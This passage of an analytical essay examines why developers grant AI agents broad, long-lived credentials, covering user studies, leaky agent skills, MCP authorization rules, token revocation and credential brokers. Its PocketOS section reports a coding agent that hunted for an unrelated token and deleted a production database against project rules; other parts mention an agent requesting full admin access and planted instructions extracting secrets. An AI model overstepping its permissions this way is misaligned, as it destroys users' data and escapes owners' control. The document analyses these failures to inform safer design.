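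Some user settings are a better parallel. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. For 5% of users the rule covered any command, and for another 43% it covered a general-purpose program such as Python, which can run almost anything.

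A blanket rule that lets an agent run Python is like a broad static key, because it is a standing permission that goes far beyond the current task. Anthropic says that many users set up such rules for convenience, which fits the claim that developers put speed first. But the company doesn't say how it knows this, and some users may not realise that an agent allowed to run Python can in practice run anything.

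Approving a prompt does occasionally issue a credential. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent requested a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Anthropic says auto mode blocked the request. A tired user who clicked "approve" would have unintentionally granted far more access than anyone had asked for.

In other cases no prompt appears. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in rules allow it to read files without approval, so a user who would refuse to let it open a file full of keys may never be asked.

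### When security does not come to mind

Surveys are a poor way to find out what people fail to think about, because the question brings it to mind. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched developers work instead. They first interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI tools. All but one then agreed to think aloud while doing a coding task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, which left 14 for that part of the study.

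The participants could add a feature that lets users update their profiles, set up a new project, or fix a bug that mixed up users' uploaded files. Each task had security implications that the instructions did not mention. None of the 14 participants brought up security in their first prompt to the agent, and only two caught a flaw that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the profile code accepted any user ID sent with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and the agent raised a type of attack he hadn't considered.

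According to one passage in the paper, 12 of the 14 left security out of their first prompts, which contradicts the abstract and the other results. This is probably a mistake, since 12 is the number who caught no unstated flaw.

The participants had just spent part of an hour talking about security, and some had named the same kinds of flaw that they then failed to mention. Bappy and colleagues conclude that neither a lack of knowledge nor carelessness is the main problem. The general conversation about security did not work as a reminder, whereas in the password experiments a prompt about the task itself did. This may also be why developers who knew of incidents were no more careful about approvals, because a developer can know about an incident for months without thinking of it when the agent asks to run a command.

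Many of the engineers said they deal with security when they review the code, so some who left it out of their prompts may have meant to come back to it. But 12 of the 14 either did not review the result for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. One said he was happy with the output for a research session but wouldn't be in his real job. The sample was small and recruited through professional networks, and the participants had nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence that engineers who know about security can fail to act on it than of how often they do.

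Bappy and colleagues blame the design of the AI coding tools, which they say focuses on making code work. Their study can't confirm this, because it had no comparison group that worked without AI or with a tool that prompted them about security. But they cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and warnings reduced developers' use of insecure AI suggestions.

None of the tasks required participants to choose a credential for an agent. The closest task was setting up a new project, which the researchers included partly to see whether people would think about managing secrets. But some participants described limiting what their agents could do. One took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want. Another participant became alarmed during the session when he realised that the agent could run scripts on his computer.

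Both reacted to something they had seen the agent do or discovered it could do. A developer who grants an agent too wide a scope has no such experience until something goes wrong.

### What skill developers leave in their code

Most of this evidence concerns people who use agents. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the work of people who build skills for agents. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, an online marketplace, and searched their text and code for signs of credentials. They ran 3,156 suspicious skills in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, and three researchers reviewed the 1,427 that seemed to leak. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, of which 83 were malicious and 437 appeared to leak by accident.

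The 437 contained 1,371 separate issues.

| How the credential leaked | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| In debug output and similar messages | 1,007 | 352 |
| Written directly into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passed through command lines or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Left behind in temporary files, caches or command histories | 5 | 5 |

A skill can appear in more than one row. The debug leaks usually begin when a developer prints a value, such as a token, to check that the code works, and forgets to remove the line before publishing. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token. On the developer's own machine, the printed text just appears on the screen. When an agent runs the skill, the software around the model adds that text to the model's context, where someone who can question or manipulate the agent may be able to extract it.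 Keeping more logs can therefore expose more secrets.

This pattern looks much more like forgetting, or not knowing what an agent does with printed text, than like choosing speed over safety, since deleting the line would take only a few seconds. Chen and colleagues describe it as a mismatch between what developers assume about their own machines and how agents run code.

It is less clear why developers write keys directly into code. They may do so knowingly because it is quicker than setting up proper storage, perhaps meaning to fix it later.

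Chen and colleagues attribute the 437 cases to "developer negligence", but they did not measure anyone's motives. The reviewers compared each skill's behavior with its documentation and did not interview the developers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that classifying intent is inherently subjective. The reviewers' agreement was high (0.88, where 1 is perfect), but this shows only that they applied the same rules in the same way.

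The label "negligence" also covers very different behaviour. Of the 437 skills, 237 did not leak consistently in ordinary use and qualified because they leaked after the researchers planted a malicious instruction in material that the skill read. Failing to foresee such an attack differs from publishing a password. The label also does not distinguish between a developer who saw the risk and published anyway, one who forgot, and one who never knew, just as the founder of the software company PocketOS did not know how much his token could access.

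Not every developer was careless, either. About half of the sampled skills, 8,679, contained words or patterns that the researchers associated with credentials, and the 437 with leaks make up 5% of those, though the tests probably missed some. The study also measured only whether credentials leaked, not how much access they gave or how long they lasted, so a skill that handles its secrets safely may still require a static key with broad access.

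Chen and colleagues suggest that AI coding tools are part of the problem. In 72% of the cases with credentials written into the code, the project's history showed signs of AI assistance, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude. They don't give the share for skills without such credentials. If it is also 72%, which wouldn't be surprising among people who write skills for AI agents, then AI assistance makes no difference. GitGuardian did compare Claude Code with humans, and the gap between them had closed by December 2025.

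After Chen and colleagues reported the leaks to the marketplace, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials written into the code. That fits inattention, since a specific warning about a specific key was enough to prompt a fix. But a developer who had knowingly taken a shortcut would also want to remove the key once strangers had found it, and deleting a line takes little effort. Deleting the line doesn't revoke the key, and the researchers found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies of the projects, where anyone could still get them.

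## The case that platforms make the unsafe choice the default

Developers who are in a hurry and developers who aren't thinking about security both tend to accept the first credential that works. If the first one offered could only read orders and expired after an hour, neither would give the shop's support agent a permanent key with 12 permissions. On this view, haste and inattention are roughly constant, and the credential a developer ends up with depends on what the service, the protocol and the agent tool offer first, so the cause lies with the people who design them.

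If platform defaults lead developers to grant broad access, the same developer with the same deadline should end up with a narrower credential when the page offers one by default. This prediction fails if developers who start with a narrow credential take extra steps to widen it.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. There are two first-hand accounts. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a little over 30 hours afterwards. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, replied within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

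Crane created a token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses) with Railway's command-line tool, and the token ended up in a file on a company machine. He did not know that it also worked for everything else in Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service.

On 24 April (the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found the domain token in a file unrelated to the task.

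The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the delete command and the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production data, which PocketOS's customers were using. Crane said that it also held the backups and that the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own action is weak evidence of the cause. But a token that worked only in staging would have made that mistake harmless, because the server would have refused the request.

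### Could Crane have made a narrower token?

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years. Abdelwahab contradicts this, listing three kinds of token: an account token that reaches everything the customer has, a workspace token for one team's projects, and a project token that a developer can restrict to one environment. He also lists OAuth, which lets outside apps act for a user with permissions the user has approved.

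Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a program can act, so Crane was wrong about environments. But the only token Abdelwahab mentions that limits what a program can do there is OAuth, which wasn't meant for Crane's purpose. Crane needed a token only for managing domains, and Abdelwahab's list doesn't include one.

Even the right scope, which Abdelwahab claims existed, might not have saved this database. Custom domains usually belong to a live site, so the narrowest token that could do Crane's task may well have been a project token for the production environment. If that token could also delete volumes, which Abdelwahab doesn't address, the agent's request would still have succeeded. A better default would, however, have kept the agent out of PocketOS's other projects.

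Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which type to pick, and that the "path of least resistance" gave Crane more access than the work required. This is better evidence than Crane's complaint because companies rarely admit such problems with their own product while a customer is consulting lawyers.

### What PocketOS lost, and what Railway changed

Reports of the damage differ mainly because they describe the situation on different days. When Crane wrote, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could find, and Crane had spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary from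 27 April, still lists significant data loss.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway has an interest in saying so, but it held the data and wrote later than Crane, so its account is more reliable on the final outcome. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, which would explain why Crane thought they were gone.

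The loss was therefore temporary, but that was little help to the firms whose customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars when there was no record of their bookings.

Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts relied on the API carrying out any authenticated command. Railway had designed this default for scripts, which are written by people who know in advance which command will run, but it also applied to agents.

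Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion through the API, and also delayed the deletion of backups. This supports the argument that designers matter, because one company made mistaken API deletions reversible for all its customers without any of them having to replace a token. But the delay doesn't limit what a token can do or make it expire. It also can't undo a data theft, since a thief who copies a customer list still has it after 48 hours. About the token page, Abdelwahab promised only that Railway would look at it again.

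Other parties' choices mattered besides Railway's. PocketOS kept a powerful token where a coding agent could open it. Cursor's agent sent a destructive request although, by Crane's account, both Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane doesn't say whether anyone had allowed the agent to run commands without approval, so we can't tell whether Cursor's default setting or a changed one let the request through.

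### Two ways into the same service

At the time, Railway was promoting a remote MCP server as another way to connect agents. Abdelwahab describes it as the opposite of the token page in nearly every respect. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access. The tokens are short-lived, and none are stored in a file on the user's machine.

Crane claimed that this server used the same authorization model as the token that had just been used to delete his data, which doesn't fit Abdelwahab's description. But Abdelwahab overstates the server's safety by claiming that an agent can't "go rogue" through it because it offers only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or for the wrong reason.

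If Abdelwahab's description is accurate, the same company could give one developer a long-lived token for a whole account and another, equally careless, a short-lived token for only the projects they had picked. This is about as close as the incident comes to testing the argument, but nobody has compared the developers who chose each route, and those who connect through MCP may differ in other ways.

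### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The designers of a protocol influence everyone who builds on it, while a service chooses defaults only for its own customers. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), part of MCP's first release that November, left authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own arrangements.

According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, early users downloaded MCP servers and ran them locally. Few strangers can reach a program on someone's own laptop, so leaving out authentication was less reckless than it sounds. But a developer who put such a server online had no standard way to check who was calling it.

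Model Context Protocol (2025) added optional OAuth in March of that year. The specification requires clients to store tokens securely, but only recommends that servers enforce expiry and that token lifetimes be limited "based on security requirements", with no number given. A developer who issued tokens valid for a year would have ignored a recommendation without clearly violating a requirement.

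Three more revisions followed. In June 2025, the protocol began requiring clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that a malicious server can't obtain one that works elsewhere (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November 2025 revision added the method servers use to ask for more scope when a task needs it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The July 2026 revision requires clients to tie stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them, and to check that any issuer named in a reply is the one they expected (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

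That last check prevents an attack in which a client sends one server's authorization code to another. Model Context Protocol (2026) says the check takes little effort and the attack is more common in MCP than elsewhere, because a single MCP client typically deals with many servers.

The mandatory rules mostly govern where a token comes from and where it may go. The two limits that would have mattered most for a token like Crane's are still largely recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. Authorization itself is still optional, although a tutorial from the Model Context Protocol project strongly recommends it for servers that handle personal data or need an audit.

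The rules on scope set a default that can be broad. When a server first refuses a client for lack of a token, it should name the scopes the client needs. If it names none, then under the Model Context Protocol rules the client should request every scope in the server's published "scopes_supported" list. The protocol's designers intend this list to hold only the minimum for basic use. But a developer who takes the name literally might list all 12 of the shop's permissions, and every client that follows the rules would then request them all. The user could still decline, but many would probably approve because they want to use the connection and see only one approval button.

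Some of the July changes help agents keep access for longer. They describe how clients can request refresh tokens and clarify that clients should keep earlier scopes when asking for new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation defends both changes on the grounds that an agent's task may run for a long time, span several systems and need more permissions along the way. That goal is reasonable, but it means the designers were weighing expiry and narrow scope against the risk of interrupted work, much as developers do.

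Improvements to a specification also take time to reach developers. Stack Overflow (2026) advised them in January to check which version their clients supported, because the June 2025 version was still more widely implemented than November's. Many developers that month therefore could not yet use the specified method for requesting scope step by step.

Not every optional rule is an unsafe default. A server that publishes train times may not need to authenticate callers, and most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. The standard's designers also can't force anyone to comply, so a stricter rule might only have led to more servers that broke it. They have more direct influence over the ready-made code that developers copy, which may affect whether authorization is on at the start more than the standard's wording does.

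Other agent protocols also leave important protections to whoever sets them up. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared three that let agents exchange messages and tasks. They describe Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) as using OAuth with short-lived tokens that carry an agent's identity, but note that its scopes are too coarse. They assessed A2A from the literature and did not test it, so their description doesn't prove that the protocol limits how long tokens last.

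The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), developed under the Linux Foundation, accepts bearer tokens and makes two stronger protections optional: certificates that identify both sides of a connection, and signatures that reveal whether someone has altered a message. When Louck and colleagues tested ACP without strict enforcement of signatures, they found that attackers could tamper with messages and extract data. The third protocol, CORAL, had a sounder design, but its public implementation failed to check properly who was connecting, so developers who download that code don't get the protection the design calls for.

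### Why keys in the environment tend to be static

MCP's OAuth rules cover only servers that a client reaches over the web. Local servers should instead take their credentials from environment variables, each of which is a name and a text value, such as an API key. A variable has no field for a scope or an expiry date, so any limit has to come from the service that issued the key.

Developers often keep these settings in an environment file, a plain text file in the project folder that a program normally reads only once, at startup. This favours static keys, which keep working without a restart. If a developer puts a one-hour token in the file, the server will lose access after an hour unless something supplies a new token and restarts it. Developers can therefore end up with long-lived keys even if nobody who designed the arrangement preferred them.

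A coding agent that opens the file can use the key for requests the MCP server would never make, much as the PocketOS agent did with the domain token.

Agents that manage a person's accounts and files need even more keys. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, needs a key for a language model, credentials for the user's accounts, and access to local files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one built with security as a main goal. In all four, the code that decides which files the agent may open ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so neither was protected from the other.

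Pirch and colleagues found that running these agents safely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, which amounts to an unsafe default. They also observe that the mainstream versions aim for broad functionality and ease of use, and often add security in ways that preserve usability. Users may want this, since OpenClaw became the sixth most-starred project on GitHub within about five months.

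### Defaults in finished agents

People who use finished agents get different defaults, some of them cautious. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial products in late May and early June. Claude asked for approval by default, as did Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission and had no setting to approve actions in advance.

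ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, was the exception. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for it, and it opened Gmail without the permission that the ordinary mode needed.

Michael and Roesner found less obvious problems in the cautious products. Claude's chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. It once created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, apparently because a second model had approved the action. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a user who had granted access to a folder could not revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it, and the only remedies the researchers found were using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the app.

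A permission that a user can't revoke is close to a static key. Defaults explain this case better than Railway's, because the user had no safer option. But this explanation applies to people who use agents, and explains little about why a builder would give a customer-facing agent too much access.

Companies can also make the choice for their employees. In Claude, an administrator can now approve an MCP connection once for a whole organization, and employees get access through the groups they already belong to, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. Employees then don't have to create tokens or decide where to keep them. But if the administrator approves too much access, everyone in the group gets it.

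The defaults differ widely, even within one company.

| Kind of access | Reach if nobody narrows it | Duration if nobody ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Railway token, as Crane created it | Everything in the account | Long-lived |
| Railway's remote MCP server | Workspaces and projects the user picked | Short-lived |
| Remote MCP server that names no scopes | Every scope on the server's list | Up to the authorization server, with a short life advised |
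| Local MCP server | Whatever the key in the environment permits | Indefinite if the key is static |
| Claude Cowork's folder access | The folder | As long as the old session remains |

### Safer options that developers ignore

The main objection is that careful developers already have what they need. Railway offered project tokens, but Crane used an account token. After the incident, a customer called sungkhum asked on Railway's forum whether the company would fix its infrastructure, and someone replied that anyone who didn't leave a production key in a random file, "like this guy did", should be fine (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). In Atwell's survey, most people who handled secrets insecurely also used secure methods, so they can't have lacked the means.

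The reply is that an available option helps only people who know they need it, and a developer who has just created a working token has no reason to look for a narrower one. Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete production volumes, and that nothing on Railway's page had warned him. His account shifts blame away from himself, but Railway's admission about the page supports it.

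I find this reply convincing about scope and much less so about the rest of the chain.

With a better page, Crane might have gotten a narrower token, but he could still have left it in a file the agent could read and kept it there after he finished with the domains.

Platforms also have reasons for their defaults. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately because customers' scripts depended on immediate execution. A service that issues narrow tokens by default will probably get more failed calls and more complaints from customers whose programs stop working. If services choose broad defaults to avoid this, the defaults partly reflect developers' own preference for speed, so the first explanation also helps explain the platforms' choices.

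One incident can't show how widely platforms make the unsafe choice the default, because Crane saw only one page. A stronger case would need a record of which scope and expiry GitHub, the large cloud providers and the companies that sell access to language models select in advance when a developer creates a key, and whether they offer a key that never expires. It would also need a record of the credentials developers actually create. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a broad GitHub token, but the token's breadth alone doesn't show whether developers chose it or accepted the default. If most developers keep whatever the page selects, whether broad or narrow, the default largely determines how much access their credentials have. A safer default would mainly add a click, however, if developers widen narrow tokens as soon as they see them.

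## The case that existing access systems do not fit agents

A developer may have a good reason to widen a narrow token. Suppose a programmer connects a coding agent to GitHub and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, this takes two read-only tools, so a token that can only read that repository is enough. She then asks the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and her next request may concern another repository. She can create a new token for every request, approve an extension each time, or issue one broad token on the first day.

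On this view, even a careful developer on a well-designed platform will often issue a broad credential, because she can't know the right scope in advance or match a token's lifetime to the length of the task. She also can't be sure that cancelling a token will stop work already started with it.

### Choosing the scope before the agent has a plan

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. The user gets the report either way, but the second option also gives the records to the service, and a user who approved "prepare a report" never said whether that was acceptable.

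*AI Identity* (2026) traces the problem to OAuth's design, which assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one client to one service. It argues that developers who use OAuth unmodified for agents end up letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a broad static key.

This overstates the need for a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) notes that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue after the user had left. The user has to return only when the agent needs more access than they first approved. That is an obstacle for a general-purpose agent working overnight, but not for the shop's support agent, whose task of looking up orders stays the same from day to day, so its developer could have chosen the right scope at the start.

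Unpredictable plans also can't explain why nearly all the GitHub workflows mentioned earlier had more permissions than they needed, since those workflows follow steps written in advance.

### A six-hour job with one-hour tokens

Suppose the shop's accountant asks an agent to check a year of orders against the payment records. The job takes six hours, and the authorization server issues one-hour tokens, so the agent needs five renewals. If the fourth renewal fails, the job may stop with two hours left. The conversation about the parcel ends after 20 minutes, but its token works for another 40 unless the client revokes it.

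The developer could ask for a six-hour token instead, but the job might finish in two hours or take seven. With a static key, she doesn't have to guess how long the job will run.

A refresh token lets the agent renew its access without involving the accountant. But if the agent holds the refresh token, a thief who breaks into its machine can still steal a long-lived secret, just as with a static key. The refresh token is still a small improvement, since the authorization server can refuse the next renewal.

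The other option is a credential broker, a separate service that holds the secret and makes the authenticated call for the agent. When the agent asks the broker for an order, the broker attaches the credential, renews it if necessary and returns the result. The agent never has the refresh token or the access token.

| Arrangement for the six-hour job | What a thief could copy from the agent | How long the copy works |
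|---|---|---|
| Static key, replaced yearly | The key | Up to a year |
| One six-hour token | The token | Up to six hours |
| One-hour tokens, agent renews them | An access token and the refresh token | Until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it |
| Broker makes the calls | No credential that the service accepts | – |

The broker prevents theft of the service's credential, but someone who takes control of the agent can still send requests through the broker. The agent must also authenticate to the broker, and if it uses a static key, that key needs protecting too.

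The need to renew tokens is a weak excuse for using a static key. Ordinary programs, such as a calendar service that reads a traveller's bookings from an airline, also need to renew tokens, and refresh tokens were designed for this.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents often split a job among sub-agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a chain in which authority passes from a user to the organization that runs the agent, then to a main agent, to sub-agents, and to tools. In the six-hour job, the main agent might give the payment records to a sub-agent, which has to query the payment company on the accountant's behalf. The simplest method is to hand over the accountant's token, but then the sub-agent can do everything that token allows.

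*RFC 8693* defines a safer method called token exchange. The main agent sends the accountant's token to the authorization server and specifies which service and scope the new token should cover. It can also include a token that identifies the sub-agent. The server checks the request and, if its policy allows, issues a new token for the payment company.

The new token may name the accountant as the person represented and the sub-agent as the one acting, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. If it names only the accountant, which they call impersonation, the payment company can't tell the sub-agent from her. Either kind of token can be much narrower than the original. In one of the standard's examples, the new token works only for a single backend service and lasts one minute.

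However, the new token is a separate credential. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens, so revoking the accountant's token does not necessarily revoke the sub-agent's. They say that passing on a revocation may be desirable but leave it to each implementation. Many services check a token by verifying the issuer's signature and reading the expiry time, without contacting the issuer, so they would not detect that someone had revoked the accountant's token.

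The new token can also outlast the old one. In two of the standard's examples, the new token expires about 50 and 59 minutes after the one it came from. If the authorization server accepts the new token in another exchange and sets no overall limit, the sub-agents could keep working long after the accountant's token has expired.

The standard can record the whole chain of agents, but it requires services to base their decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields. If the payment company distrusts an agent earlier in the chain, it therefore can't refuse the sub-agent's token for that reason.

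*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes stricter rules. Systems would have to check the entire delegation chain, and no agent could pass on more permissions than it holds, though time limits would still be only a recommendation. Different kinds of token also need to describe the chain in the same way. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) says existing specifications provide the parts but no consistent format.

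South and colleagues propose three tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to both and states what the agent may do and until when. A service could then verify who had authorized which agent. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that tells a service who the user is.

The paper reports no experiment. South and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Users might have to sign in separately for every service the agent uses. The company running the sign-in system could also track the agent from one service to the next.

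### When cancelling the first token doesn't stop the work

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example of a job that can continue after it appears to have stopped. An agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker program elsewhere can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

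Shutting down the worker would stop this, but it may also interrupt a job the worker is doing for someone else whose authority is still valid. Zhu and Wang propose that each provider install a barrier at the point where an action takes effect. The barrier would reject anything that depends on the cancelled authority and let the other person's work continue.

Zhu and Wang ran the design through their own test suite, which involved no real providers. The late action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that withdrew the authority without a barrier. In two runs with both measures, the barrier stopped it. The barrier also held after a restart and against an out-of-date process. All 17 outcomes matched their expectations, which shows that the design works as specified but not that providers would install it. They acknowledge that if a provider offers no way to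 check or block pending actions, nobody can certify that the work there has stopped.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested whether revoking an agent's permissions stops its tool calls. Their setup used 16 cloud machines. Eight gateways checked the calls against stored permissions, and two receivers forwarded revocation notices to the gateways. When the notices arrived normally, none of the 225 test calls took effect after the revocation. The researchers then blocked one receiver from reaching its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) changed a file or a database.

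The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second deployment. The researchers caused the fault and had assigned exactly 112 calls to the affected gateways, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails. They also ran a live agent twice on each of ten tasks. With normal delivery, the gateways denied all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. With the fault, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes.

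Any software that stores permissions in several places, not just an agent, can miss a revocation notice. Agents probably make this problem worse by creating more unplanned sub-tasks. A short expiry limits the damage even if the notice never arrives, so unreliable revocation is a reason to use short-lived tokens rather than a static key.

*Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would let one request start revoking every token belonging to a person or program, so the operator wouldn't have to find each one. But as Liu and colleagues note, the draft's optional completion notice doesn't show whether every gateway has stopped accepting calls.

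### Working out permissions for each task

Some researchers want software to choose the scope of an agent's access after the task is given. South and colleagues suggest that a user describe the limits in plain language, such as letting an agent use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model turns this description into formal rules that list the folders, and the user checks the rules before they take effect. Ordinary software then enforces them, so a manipulated agent can't use persuasive text to get past them.

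They leave testing the translation to future work. They warn that users may miss subtle errors and that an attacker could trick the model into writing rules that are too broad. The safeguard is a person checking a list, a kind of check that tired users of coding agents often failed.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how often a system that assigns permissions by task gets them wrong. Noyan trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs. The data were 600 invented tasks at a fictional company, with 100 kept for testing. A separate rule limited each department to the permissions its staff might use.

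Together, the two measures removed 84.4% of the exposure created by giving every task all 15 permissions. This figure counts the most dangerous permissions three times as much as the least dangerous. The department limits alone removed 27.9%. But 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

| Model that predicts the permissions | Tasks denied a needed permission | Tasks given an unneeded one |
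|---|---|---|
| Noyan's small model | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with six examples | 11% | 42% |

The table leaves out the department limits, which account for the other two denials. The 84.4% figure includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. Because there were only 100 test tasks, the combined system's true rate of false denials could plausibly be between 16% and 32%.

Noyan designed the system being tested, but set a standard for it in advance. To be fit for use, the system had to deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its precision at 0.90 or above. Noyan reported that no setting met both conditions. Noyan didn't measure the added delay, but cites published benchmarks in which Claude Haiku takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to begin its answer. That delay would be trivial in a six-hour job. But a developer whose agent fails on one task in five would have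 a strong reason to switch the system off.

Noyan concludes that a better model wouldn't help much because the permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database, which covers both sensitive and harmless data, accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants. If that is right, the services that define the scopes have to act first, which returns to the argument about platforms.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes letting an agent's permissions widen during a task. The agent starts with very few and can temporarily get more, within limits set by its owner. Each added permission expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. One possible scheme deducts 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The deductions increase as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information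 out. They are 1.5 times the normal amount if the agent has had one of the three, and three times if it has had two, in which case it can't get the third at all.

The agent sees these prices when it chooses its next step, but they may not influence it much. A language model isn't inherently driven to save its budget, so a separate service would have to enforce the limits. The paper also cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary more than 30% of the time. Nobody has tested the budget scheme. An agent that used up its budget in the fourth hour of the accountant's job would fall back to its starting permissions, which could stop the work just as an expired token would.

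### A test of a credential broker

The best available test of a broker comes from Corvic AI, which sells one. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, describe the test in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. On 27 September, they ran code in the environment where Corvic's agents work and looked for any trace of the credentials that its product, Corvic Security Vault, was using on the agents' behalf.

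A call to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no credential. The researchers found none in the environment variables, the usual file locations or the request before it left. They also called three websites that echo whatever they receive, and the vault sent the credential to none of them. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

This is good evidence that a broker can keep a secret from an agent in ordinary use, though 16 checks by the vendor can't show how well the broker resists a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues didn't measure delay or test OAuth renewal, the function that matters most for the six-hour job.

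Like any vault, a broker also does not narrow a credential's scope. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score each threat out of 25 before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15.

Every call passes through the broker, so it is also a natural place to check each one. Surapani and colleagues favour deciding whether to allow each call when it is made over relying on a broad credential issued at the start. They count runtime enforcement among the main unsolved problems, along with limiting the combined effect of many calls that are each permitted.

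A broker also stores many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues recount that in 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to its store of users' secrets and advised those affected to replace their credentials.

### Short-lived credentials that companies already have

Large cloud providers have offered workload identity for years. The cloud platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity, so the program doesn't need to store a static key. The program requests a credential from the platform, receives a short-lived one tied to a role, and gets a replacement before it expires. If the shop's order database accepts these credentials, the accountant's six-hour job needs no static key, and the developer doesn't have to write code for the five renewals.

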